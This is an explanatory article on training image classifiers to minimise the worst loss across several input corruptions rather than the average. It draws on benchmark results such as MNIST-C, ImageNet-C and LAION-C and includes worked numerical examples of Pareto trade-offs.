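# Training neural networks for the worst of several corruptions, and when training for the average fails

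## What it means to train for the worst of several corruptions

Worst-case training, or minimax training, fits one machine-learning system to several kinds of damaged input. The trainer lists the kinds of damage the system may encounter, measures its performance on each, and adjusts it to improve the worst result. Improving the average result is more common. The two goals can lead to quite different systems, and the choice between them depends mostly on what the trainer knows about the conditions of use.

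Reading handwritten digits is the usual small test case. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) begin *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* with the example of character recognition, where photographed characters may be rotated or have patterned backgrounds, while low-resolution images are more likely to have noisy pixels. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Their simple network, trained only on clean digits, read 99.22% of clean test images correctly. It read 56.33% correctly when the digits were off-centre and 67.17% when an edge detector had reduced them to outlines. Most of its errors across the benchmark were on images that a person reads easily.

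### The parts of a digit reader

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here an image z, and returns a label, here one of ten digits. A neural network does this by computing ten probabilities that add up to one and returning the digit with the highest probability. Its weights are adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes, and even a small network often has hundreds of thousands of them. We write θ for all the weights together and h(z; θ) for the ten probabilities.

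Training the network requires a measure of how wrong it is on a given image. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, ℓ, which for a digit reader is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For each small batch of images, it works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the batch's average loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. This is not guaranteed to find the best weights for a neural network, but in practice it tends to find good ones.

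A corruption model is a procedure that turns a clean image into a damaged one with the same label. It might tilt a digit, put a checkerboard behind it, or add a random amount to each pixel. Keeping the same label limits the damage, since a 6 rotated 180 degrees is a 9. Mu and Gilmer therefore set the severity of each corruption by hand, high enough to reduce the networks' accuracy but low enough to keep the digit readable.

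A corruption model is a black box when the trainer can run it but can't see how it works. For example, the trainer might have software that imitates a particular scanner but no formula for how it damages images. Training is still possible because it needs only the damaged images and their labels. The corruption family is the list of m corruption models that the trainer wants the network to be robust to. It usually includes "no corruption", because a network that fails on undamaged images is of little use.

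### Three training goals

Let c_i be the i-th corruption model in the family. The per-corruption loss L_i is the network's expected loss on images that have gone through c_i:

L_i(θ) = E[ ℓ( h(c_i(z); θ), y ) ]

Here y is the correct label, and the expectation E runs over the clean images with their labels and over any randomness in the corruption itself. In practice the trainer estimates L_i by damaging a few thousand images that played no part in training and averaging the losses. All m losses depend on the same weights θ, and a change of weights that lowers one of them may raise another. The trainer can respond to this in three ways:

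- Train a specialist for each corruption: for every i separately, find weights θ_i that minimise L_i(θ). The result is m networks.
- Train for the average case: find one θ that minimises (L_1(θ) + … + L_m(θ)) / m.
- Train for the worst case: find one θ that minimises max{L_1(θ), …, L_m(θ)}. Written out, the goal is the minimum over networks of the maximum over corruptions, hence "minimax".

Specialists are the best choice when the corruption can be identified at the time of use, for example when a scanner sends its model number with each image. Otherwise, one network has to handle every corruption. Mu and Gilmer's results suggest roughly how much accuracy this loses. Networks that they fine-tuned on a single corruption each averaged 99.15% accuracy on that same corruption, while one network fine-tuned on 31 corruptions together averaged 97.60% on the same tests. The error rate nearly triples,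 from 0.85% to 2.40%, but stays far below the 8.79% of the network trained only on clean digits.

The third goal takes the maximum over corruptions, but each L_i is still an average over images. A network with a low worst-case loss can therefore fail on some images under every corruption. Choosing the most harmful corruption separately for each image is a stricter problem and has its own methods.

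### An example with two corruptions

The error rates below are invented. They describe four networks of the same size, each facing two corruptions, A and B.

| Network | Error on A | Error on B | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for A | 4% | 40% | 22% | 40% |
| Specialist for B | 35% | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Average-case training | 6% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| Worst-case training | 15% | 16% | 15.5% | 16% |

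The average-trained network has the lower mean error, 14% against 15.5%, but the minimax network has the lower worst-case error, 16% against 22%. Switching from the first to the second raises the error on A by nine points and lowers the error on B by six. Near-equal errors like 15% and 16% are typical of a minimax solution, because as long as one corruption is clearly the worst, the trainer can usually reduce its error by giving up some accuracy on the other.

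The table uses error rates because they are easy to read, but training minimises cross-entropy. A corruption that causes a few very confident mistakes may have the largest loss without having the largest error rate. A trainer who cares about errors should therefore check both measures.

It helps to work out what happens for other mixtures. Let p be the share of inputs that arrive with corruption B, with A on all the rest. The average-trained network then has an error rate of 6 + 16p per cent and the minimax network 15 + p. The two are equal at p = 0.6. Doing the same for the specialists gives the best of the four networks at each p:

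- below 0.1, the specialist for A;
- from 0.1 to 0.6, the average-trained network;
- from 0.6 to about 0.645, the minimax network;
- above that, the specialist for B.

So a trainer who knows p has reason to pick the minimax network only when p falls in a very narrow band, and even then could probably do better by training a new network on the right mixture. But the minimax network's error rate stays between 15% and 16% for every p, while the average-trained network's can range from 6% to 22%. More generally, for any family of corruptions, the expected loss under any mixture of the listed corruptions is at most the largest L_i. The bound does not cover corruptions missing from the list.

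### Which deployments justify which goal

If the trainer knows how often each corruption occurs, the right goal is the average loss weighted by those frequencies, because that is the loss to expect in use. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, give the example of a search engine that drops an input feature whenever computing it takes too long. Engineers can measure how often that happens and train with features missing at the same rate. Van der Maaten and colleagues also criticize earlier minimax methods for preparing for a worst case that is very unlikely to occur in practice. More recent evidence favours using knowledge of the corruption. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), the best level of corruption in the training data was roughly the level in the test data, and training on clean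 images gave worse results on corrupted test images.

An average with equal weights, by contrast, rests on a guess that all the corruptions are equally frequent. In the table, this means assuming that p is one half. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur with roughly their real-world frequency. Their benchmark, however, scores a network by the plain mean over 15 corruption types, after dividing each error by that of an older network to adjust for difficulty. Later work has mostly kept the plain mean. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports average accuracy over 19 corruptions at five severities, and Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, averages over 15 corruptions of MNIST digits. The plain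 mean is a sensible convention for comparing methods, but that is weak evidence that a particular camera will encounter fog and motion blur equally often.

When the frequencies are unknown, the reason to train for the worst case is insurance. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich's tutorial on worst-case decision rules, describes their conservatism as a premium for protection against the worst scenario. In the table, worst-case training raises mean error by 1.5 points if A and B turn out equally common, and by nine points if B never occurs. Knowing the overall frequencies does not always settle the choice. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same reader to many offices, and each office has one scanner with one characteristic kind of damage. An office with corruption B gets 22% errors from the average-trained network every day, however rare B is among the manufacturer's customers.

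The worst-case rule can demand an absurdly large sacrifice. Sniedovich recounts an objection that the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1951. One action yields 100 in the first of two scenarios and nothing in the second, while another yields 1 in both. The worst-case rule picks the second action. Arrow thought this unreasonable, since nature has no motive for bringing about the bad scenario. The objection is strong when the sacrifice is that lopsided, but much weaker for a trade of nine points against six.

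Two modifications from the same period soften the rule. In 1952 the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed fixing a tolerance, keeping only the options whose worst case is within that tolerance of the best achievable, and choosing among those by the average. A tolerance of five points excludes the average-trained network in the table, because its worst error of 22% is six points above the minimax network's 16%. If the tolerance is six points, the average-trained network qualifies and is chosen for its lower average error. Leonard Savage's 1951 version compares each option with the best one available in the same scenario and minimises the largest shortfall. The largest shortfall is 17 points for the average-trained network, on B, and 11 for the minimax network, so Savage's rule and the plain worst-case rule both choose the minimax network here. The two rules can disagree when one corruption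 is much harder than the others for every network.

Arrow's objection no longer holds when there really is an opponent. Spam is the standard example, because spammers watch what the filter blocks and change their messages accordingly. Past frequencies are then a poor guide, because the mixture of inputs depends on which filter is in use. An opponent who can choose A or B, and who knows the networks in the table, picks B every time. The error rate is then 22% for the average-trained network and 16% for the minimax network.

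### Where the problem comes from

Minimising the largest error is an old idea, which Sniedovich traces to eighteenth-century work on measurement errors by Johann Heinrich Lambert and Leonhard Euler. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced it as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. *Abraham Wald* (2008), in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, dates his principle of minimising the maximum risk to 1939 and notes some disagreement over how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) later used theorems about zero-sum two-person games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to prove that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions.

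Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, applied this reasoning to classifiers whose inputs lose features after training. Their examples include spam filters and a camera whose pixels fail one by one. They noted that training with random deletions may not match the deletions that occur in use. They trained instead against an adversary who may set up to K features of each input to zero, choosing the most damaging ones. They tested the classifier on pairs of MNIST digits, with 50 training images per digit, and deleted pixels from the test images at random. As they deleted more pixels, its error rate rose more slowly than that of a standard linear classifier, so training for the worst case helped even without an adversary.

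Globerson and Roweis also described a milder version, in which the adversary has to delete the same features from every input. This is already worst-case training over a corruption family, with each possible set of deleted pixels as one corruption model. But an image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 10^22 different sets of ten pixels, and they saw no efficient way to solve the problem without going through them all. Two years later, *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) offered a linear-programming approximation and an online method for the same general kind of damage.

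Chen and colleagues formulated the problem as it is presented here. They allowed any finite list of corruption models, each treated as a black box, instead of assuming that all corruption is deletion. They also moved beyond linear classifiers. Their method repeatedly calls an ordinary training procedure, so it applies to any network that procedure can fit. The formulation is not specific to images, and Chen and colleagues also used it to choose which members of a social network should receive a message first when the true pattern of influence could be any one of m graphs and the choice has to work tolerably well on the worst of them.

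## Listing the corruptions and training the simple baselines first

Minimax training starts from a list of corruptions, which many people take from a benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still uses it, together with two later suites: ImageNet-C-bar, with ten more corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, with twelve, many of them based on the three-dimensional geometry of the scene. These suites were made to compare networks, and a list that is good for comparison can be a poor one to train on. A badly chosen corruption can have all the weight in a maximum, whereas it has only a fifteenth of the weight in an average over 15 corruptions.

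### Which corruptions to include

It is better to begin from the deployment: the scanners in use, the compression settings, the backgrounds that customers photograph. The trainer then needs to know which entries are really different from each other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose a way to measure this. For two corruptions c1 and c2, they train three identical networks: m0 on clean images, m1 with c1 added to the training images, and m2 with c2 added. They define a network's robustness R to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is then

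overlap(c1, c2) = max{ 0, ½ × [ (R2(m1) − R2(m0)) / (R2(m2) − R2(m0)) + (R1(m2) − R1(m0)) / (R1(m1) − R1(m0)) ] }

where R2(m1) is the robustness to c2 of the network trained on c1, and so on. The first fraction is the share of m2's improvement on c2 that m1 achieves without having seen c2. The second is the same thing in the other direction. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 when training on either does nothing for the other.

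In ImageNet-C, the noises overlap strongly with each other. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlap significantly, and all of them damage texture. An average over the benchmark therefore counts texture damage several times. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also warns against this flaw. Laugros and colleagues recommend adding a corruption only if it doesn't overlap with any already on the list.

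That advice is stricter than necessary for minimax training. A second copy of a corruption doesn't change the largest loss, so repetition only adds computing time. Omitting a corruption is more serious, because the guarantee covers only the corruptions on the list. Laugros and colleagues found two very simple corruptions, a plain border and a plain square covering part of the picture, that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C.

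Combinations of corruptions need their own entries in the list. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) apply one corruption at a time so they can tell what caused a change, but they concede that mixed damage may be closer to some real deployments. If a scanner both tilts and blurs, low losses on tilting and on blurring separately don't guarantee a low loss on the two together.

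### How severe to make them

When corruptions have a severity setting, the trainer can list each severity as a separate member of the family, which turns 15 types at five severities into 75 entries, or write one corruption model per type that picks a severity at random for each image. The second option keeps the list short but averages the loss over severities before taking the maximum over types, so good results at low severities can offset a failure at the highest.

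How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using 133 corrupted settings. On one of its two question sets, averaged over nine models, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while a mild "glass blur" lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions caused at their highest severity. Depending on the model, between about 65% and 90% of the mild settings lowered accuracy by at most one point, and the single worst setting lowered it by between 26 and 34. So a long list probably contains many corruptions that never affect the worst case and a few that determine it, and the trainer has to run a network on them to tell them apart.

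The most severe corruptions need the most care. Suppose one corruption erases the digit completely. If the ten digits are equally common, the best prediction for a blank image gives each digit a probability of one tenth, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Every network's largest loss is then at least 2.30. But a network that ignores its input and always gives each digit a probability of one tenth has a loss of exactly ln 10 on every corruption, and on clean digits too. By the minimax criterion, no network is better than this useless one. Average-case training still works when the list includes such a corruption, because the blank images add a roughly constant amount to the mean loss, and lowering the other losses still lowers the mean.

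Less extreme versions occur in real benchmarks. On ImageNet-3DCC at severity 5, the small image networks in *Later Is Better* (2026) classified only 15.5% to 17% of images correctly under "bit error", which imitates data garbled in transmission. They averaged about 42% accuracy over all twelve corruptions. Minimax training on that suite would probably put most of its weight on bit error.

Benchmark designers sometimes want corruptions that are nearly impossible to classify. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) sets the top intensity of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess, which leaves room for future models to improve. In its "stickers" distortion, small patches from other pictures cover about 92% of the object at the top intensity. Even a large network fine-tuned on the LAION-C distortions classified only 14.3% of those images correctly,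 compared with 6.25% for guessing among the 16 classes. In a training family, a corruption like that should be weakened or dropped unless it occurs in deployment.

Clean images belong on the list too. In *Distortion Robust Image Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2018) started from a network with 92.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Fine-tuning it on Gaussian noise (a random amount added to each pixel) reduced that to 49.6%, and fine-tuning on blur reduced it to 55.4%. Listing "no corruption" as one entry gives only limited protection, because clean images usually have the smallest loss and affect the maximum only if they become the worst case. A trainer who wants more protection can mix clean images into every entry. Laugros and colleagues, for example, left half of each training batch uncorrupted.

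### Two baselines and the table they produce

Once the m corruptions are listed, the first networks to train are one specialist per corruption and one network on the equal mixture. For the mixture, the training program applies one corruption, chosen uniformly at random, to each image. The expected loss is then the mean of the per-corruption losses, so this is average-case training and needs no special algorithm.

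Testing every network on every corruption gives a cross-test table. The entry in row i and column j is the loss on corruption j of the network trained on corruption i, and the network trained on the equal mixture has its own row. The table takes m + 1 training runs, one for each corruption and one for the mixture, which can take a long time. The thirty networks that Laugros and colleagues trained for ImageNet-C took two weeks on one graphics processor, even with a tenth of the ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning all the networks from one common starting point usually takes less compute.

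Hossain and colleagues published part of such a table for VGG16, a standard image network of the time. These are their accuracies on ImageNet in per cent, with each distorted column averaged over five strengths:

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 92.6 | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| Noise specialist | 49.6 | 55.3 | 12.0 |
| Blur specialist | 55.4 | 16.2 | 39.9 |
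| Noise and blur together | 75.8 | 54.3 | 30.1 |
| Five distortions together | 74.1 | 49.2 | 38.3 |

The noise and blur specialists each do worse on the other's distortion than the network trained only on clean images, so noise and blur have an overlapping score of zero. The network trained on both comes within about a point of the noise specialist on noise but scores nearly ten points below the blur specialist on blur. Training on all five distortions, including motion blur, recovers most of the loss on Gaussian blur but loses five points on noise.

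Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran an earlier and more systematic experiment, the best known of this kind, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained nine copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, from scratch. They trained one copy on undamaged colour pictures and each of the others on one manipulation, such as low contrast, rotation or blur, at strengths drawn at random from those used in testing. The networks trained on manipulated images were far more accurate than human observers on the manipulation they were trained on.

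The networks transferred badly between types of noise, even types that look similar to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored near the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, and vice versa.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on an even mix of uniform noise and one other manipulation. This improved results on both, but these networks had trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A network trained only on uniform noise also improved when given 200 passes, so much of the gain may have come from the longer training. They also trained two networks on everything except one kind of noise. Each reached high accuracy on all eight conditions it had seen, which is encouraging for someone with a fixed list of corruptions, because the conditions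 were quite different and the networks were ordinary ones. On the noise left out, they scored between 11% and 14%, while a network trained only on that noise scored above 70%.

Specialising in one corruption can also reduce accuracy on others, in a fairly regular pattern. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a network with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 15 corruptions. Accuracy on shot noise, a grainy noise typical of low light, rose from 68% to 92%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on reduced contrast.

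Their explanation uses spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry overall light and shade to fine ones that carry detail. Noise has a much larger share of its energy in the fine patterns than natural photographs do, so training on noise makes a network rely on the broad ones. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter those broad patterns. Yin and colleagues checked this by adding noise restricted to particular frequencies. When the noise was confined to the broadest patterns, the noise-trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

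They also report limits to this explanation. They trained on noise built to have the same frequency profile as fog, expecting it might help with fog, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Frequency can help the trainer guess which rows of the table will conflict, but the trainer still has to measure them.

Their results also show why accuracy on the worst corruption should be examined separately from the mean. Noise training raised mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77% to 83%, but accuracy on the worst corruption rose only from 54% to 57%, and the worst corruption changed from impulse noise to contrast. Adversarial training, which adds small changes to the training images computed to cause mistakes, had a slightly lower mean of 81% but a much higher accuracy of 69% on its worst corruption.

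### Sending each input to a specialist

Since each specialist is so good at its own corruption, one option is to keep them all and have the system select which to use. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) uses this approach with three VGG16 networks, one each for clean images, noise and blur. A much smaller gating network takes each image as input and assigns a weight to each specialist. The system then outputs the weighted average of the specialists' probabilities.

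To train the gating network, the researchers first used held-out images to find the best weights for every type and level of distortion. These weights were nearly equal for light distortion, but for heavy distortion almost all the weight went to the matching specialist. The gating network then learned to predict the weights from the image alone, so nobody has to specify the type of distortion.

Dodge and Karam measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all damage levels. Across four data sets, a single network trained on clean, noisy and blurred images together scored between 0.05 below and 0.01 above the matching specialists. Dodge and Karam also cite an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which joint training did much worse than the specialists. The gated system beat the matching specialist every time, by 0.01 to 0.03, presumably because averaging several networks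 helps a little even when one of them is clearly the right choice. It beat the joint network by more, 0.02 to 0.05 when averaged over noise and blur.

Routing requires three large networks instead of one. Dodge and Karam reduced the total size by letting the specialists share their later layers and keep only their early layers separate. This used about 40% of the parameters and scored slightly higher on the three data sets where they tried it. But they tested only two kinds of damage, which they chose because they were opposites. In the larger comparison by Hossain and colleagues, with five distortions, gated specialists scored 50.7% on noise and 39.3% on blur, only about one point above the single network trained on all five. Routing is most attractive when the corruptions are easy to tell apart and the joint network scores well below the specialists.

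### How large pretrained models fare

All these experiments used networks trained on at most about a million photographs. Current vision models learn from far larger web collections, which already contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Their results on the older benchmarks have improved accordingly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model has an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 24.1 for the model's predecessor.

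Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar damage, so they built LAION-C from six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. Besides stickers, these include mosaics made of other photographs, bent vertical lines, digital glitches, overlapping geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The task has 16 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five intensities, for three large pretrained models, one of them after fine-tuning as well, and people.

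| | Mosaic | Lines | Glitch | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 57.3 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| ViT-H, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 | 87.7 |

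Large pretrained models still score unevenly across distortions. BEiT-v2-L has almost the same mean score as the average person, but its worst score is 11.8%, compared with 29.1% for the person. The worst distortion also differs among the three pretrained models: mosaics for EVA-G, stickers for ViT-H and geometric shapes for BEiT-v2-L. A trainer who starts from a pretrained model therefore can't use someone else's table to decide which corruptions are hard for that model.

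The last row is close to an equal-mixture baseline. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions applied, mainly to find out whether the benchmark was solvable. Accuracy improved by a wide margin on every distortion except the checkerboard, where it was already high, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Accuracy is still lowest on stickers, at 67.4%. Without specialists to compare with, we can't tell how much of the remaining error any network could remove, but it may not be much, since up to 92% of the object is covered.

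### How to read the table

The specialists show how much minimax training could possibly gain. Write S_j for the specialist's loss on corruption j, and suppose for the moment that no available network does better than the specialist on its own corruption. Then the worst loss of any single network is at least the largest S_j. The equal mixture is itself an available network, so an ideal minimax solution has a worst loss no higher than the mixture's. The possible gain is therefore limited:

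possible gain ≤ (largest loss of the equal mixture) − (largest specialist loss)

In Hossain and colleagues' results, the network trained on all five distortions has its worst error rate, 61.7%, on Gaussian blur. The blur specialist's error rate is 60.1%, so minimax training could lower the worst error rate by at most 1.6 points. The same network's error rate on noise is six points higher than the noise specialist's, but the plain minimax objective doesn't account for that gap because noise isn't the worst case.

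In the invented example with corruptions A and B, by contrast, the average-trained network's worst error was 22% and the larger of the two specialists' errors was 5%, so the gain could be at most 17 points. The minimax network gained six. The bound can rule out a large gain, but a high bound doesn't guarantee one, because a single network may be unable to match both specialists at once.

A specialist's loss is only an estimate of the best achievable loss, and it can be too high. Hossain and colleagues trained another network on images with random amounts of fine detail removed. It scored 43.9% on Gaussian blur, four points above the blur specialist, without training on any blurred images. When another model beats a specialist, the lower loss should replace S_j in the bound. The same numbers serve later as estimates of noise floors. The trainer should also record cross-entropy in the table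 alongside the error rates.

If the equal mixture comes close to every specialist, minimax training can gain little, and the trainer can reasonably stop there. If one column shows a large gap, it is worth training the mixture for longer before trying anything more elaborate, because with the same number of training steps, the mixture network sees each of the m corruptions only 1/m as often as its specialist does. The 200-pass networks of Geirhos and colleagues show how easily the effect of extra training can be mistaken for the benefit of a better method.

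## Why a good average can leave one corruption badly served

An equal-mixture network can have a good mean loss and still, even after long training, do much worse than the specialist on one corruption. The same thing happens with groups of people. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records. Its predictions were right for 80.0% of patients overall but for only 72.1% in the worst-served group, with groups defined by both race and gender. On a second set of records, from patients with acute coronary syndrome, the figures were 95.1% and 93.3%. The size of the gap varies with the problem, and the right remedy depends on what causes the gap.

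### How corruptions come into conflict

An image feature that survives one corruption may not survive another, which is how Yin and colleagues explained why training on noise lowered accuracy on fog. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, illustrate this kind of conflict with a linear classifier, which can only separate two classes with a straight line. Their data contain a majority group and a minority group that need different lines. Minimising the average error produced a line that correctly classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Minimising the larger of the two groups' errors gave 83% and 82%.

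Even when every corruption has equal weight, several similar ones can together form a majority. In a family with four kinds of noise and one kind of fog, fog is in much the same position as a minority group.

The trainer can look for such conflicts by comparing the corruptions' gradients. A corruption's gradient is the list of slopes of its loss with respect to every weight in the network. If the gradients of two corruptions are more than 90 degrees apart, a small step down the slope of one loss raises the other. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, measured how well gradients agreed in networks that learn several tasks at once. Agreement was lowest on the problems where a plain average of the losses did worst compared with more elaborate methods.

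Whether one network can do well on both corruptions also depends on its capacity, the range of functions it can represent. A large network has room for separate features for noise and for fog, while a small one may have to compromise. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) makes this exact for linear networks that compress each input to q numbers and predict k quantities from them. If q is at least k, one network can reach the best loss available to a linear predictor on every quantity. If q is smaller, predicting one quantity better can mean predicting another worse. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in networks that translate English into French and Chinese. Making the networks up to four times as deep improved the whole range of available trade-offs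 between the two languages.

Training for the average can leave one corruption with a high loss even when the corruptions conflict only mildly, because the effect of an update on the average depends on how much each loss changes, regardless of how high it already is. Suppose a family has ten corruptions, and a change to the network would lower nine of the losses by 0.02 each and raise the tenth by 0.15. The total falls by 0.03, so average-case training makes the change, even if the tenth loss was already the largest.

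Differences in scale make this worse. *SIMS* (2026) warns that when task losses differ by orders of magnitude, training can improve a few tasks at the expense of the rest. In an experiment by Xin and colleagues on street photographs, the loss for labelling pixels was about ten times the loss for estimating depth, and most of the best trade-offs on new images came from giving labelling less than 0.2 of the weight. *AutoScale* (2025) compared 19 sets of fixed weights and found that those that performed well tended to produce gradients of similar size across tasks. Corruptions of the same images share a loss function, so their losses are in the same units, but the loss on one corruption can still be much steeper than the loss on another.

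### When better weights are enough

A network with a single adjustable weight, x, is enough to show the effect of unequal slopes. Let the losses on two corruptions be

L_1(x) = x² and L_2(x) = 4(x − 1)²

The best x is 0 for corruption 1 and 1 for corruption 2. The equal average of the two losses has slope 5x − 4, so its minimum is at x = 0.8, where L_1 is 0.64 and L_2 is 0.16. This minimum is closer to 1 than to 0 because L_2 rises four times as fast as L_1 as x moves away from each loss's best value.

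The minimax point is where the two losses are equal. Between 0 and 1, that means x = 2(1 − x), so x = 2/3 and both losses are 4/9, or about 0.444. The slope of L_1 there is 4/3 and the slope of L_2 is −8/3. If corruption 1 has twice the weight of corruption 2, the weighted slopes cancel, and the weighted average has its minimum at the minimax point. The table gives the result of minimising the average for several weights.

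| Weight on corruption 1 | Weight on corruption 2 | Best x | L_1 | L_2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.529 | 0.298 | 0.436 |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |

The failure here comes from weighting the corruptions equally, not from averaging itself. Someone who knew to weight them 2/3 and 1/3 could get the minimax answer from one ordinary training run.

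A good average can leave one corruption badly served because of the shape of the available trade-offs. One network dominates another if it is no worse on any corruption and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs achieved by networks that no other network dominates. In the example, x = 1.2 is not on the front, because x = 1 has a lower loss on both corruptions. Every x from 0 to 1 is on it, because any move within that range lowers one loss and raises the other.

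Each network can be plotted as a point on a chart with L_1 on one axis and L_2 on the other. Minimising a weighted average then means sliding a straight line towards the origin, at an angle set by the weights, until it reaches the last available point. The front in this example bows towards the origin, so each of its points is the last one for some angle. Xin and colleagues state more generally that if all the losses are convex, every point on the front minimises the weighted average for some choice of weights. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl.

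The last column of the table shows that no network gets the equal average below 0.4, so no network gets its worst loss below 0.4 either. Other weights give other lower bounds, and the highest is 0.444, from the weights 2/3 and 1/3. This is also the lowest worst-case loss that any network achieves. The minimax theorem, which goes back to von Neumann's 1928 paper, guarantees this match under suitable conditions. It means that if the trainer picks a network to minimize the weighted loss and an opponent picks the corruption weights to maximize it, the outcome is the same whoever chooses first. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, note that this guarantee can fail when the losses aren't convex.

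### When no weights are enough

A neural network's losses are generally not convex in its parameters. Suppose training can produce only three networks, P, Q and R, and let corruption 1 have weight w and corruption 2 have weight 1 − w.

| Network | Loss on corruption 1 | Loss on corruption 2 | Worst loss | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | w |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

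R is the best single network by the minimax criterion, and it is on the Pareto front because neither P nor Q dominates it. But w and 1 − w can't both be above 0.5, so P or Q always has a lower weighted average than R. A trainer who adjusts the weights by trial and error gets Q whenever w is below 0.5 and P whenever it is above. Either network fails completely on one corruption, and raising that corruption's weight far enough produces the network that fails completely on the other.

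On the chart, R and the origin lie on opposite sides of the straight line from P to Q, so R is never the last point that a line sliding towards the origin reaches. If R's losses were 0.4 instead of 0.6, R would lie on the same side as the origin, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

The two sides of the minimax theorem no longer match, because the best lower bound from any weights is 0.5, at w = 0.5, while the best single network has a worst loss of 0.6. Tossing a coin for each image to choose between P and Q closes this gap, since the expected loss on either corruption is then 0.5. Hu and colleagues point out that this works in general. The expected losses of a random choice between two networks lie on the straight line between their points, so these choices fill in the hollows in the front. This is why the algorithm of Chen and colleagues returns a distribution over networks.

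The three networks are made up, but Hu and colleagues found hollows of this kind with real data. They trained linear networks with a single hidden unit to predict the torques of three robot arms, weighting the three losses in 100,000 random ways. The resulting networks clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, so they fitted one or two of the arms well and the rest poorly. Two methods that compute each step from the separate gradients of all three losses reached balanced solutions in the middle of the front, which none of the weightings had produced.

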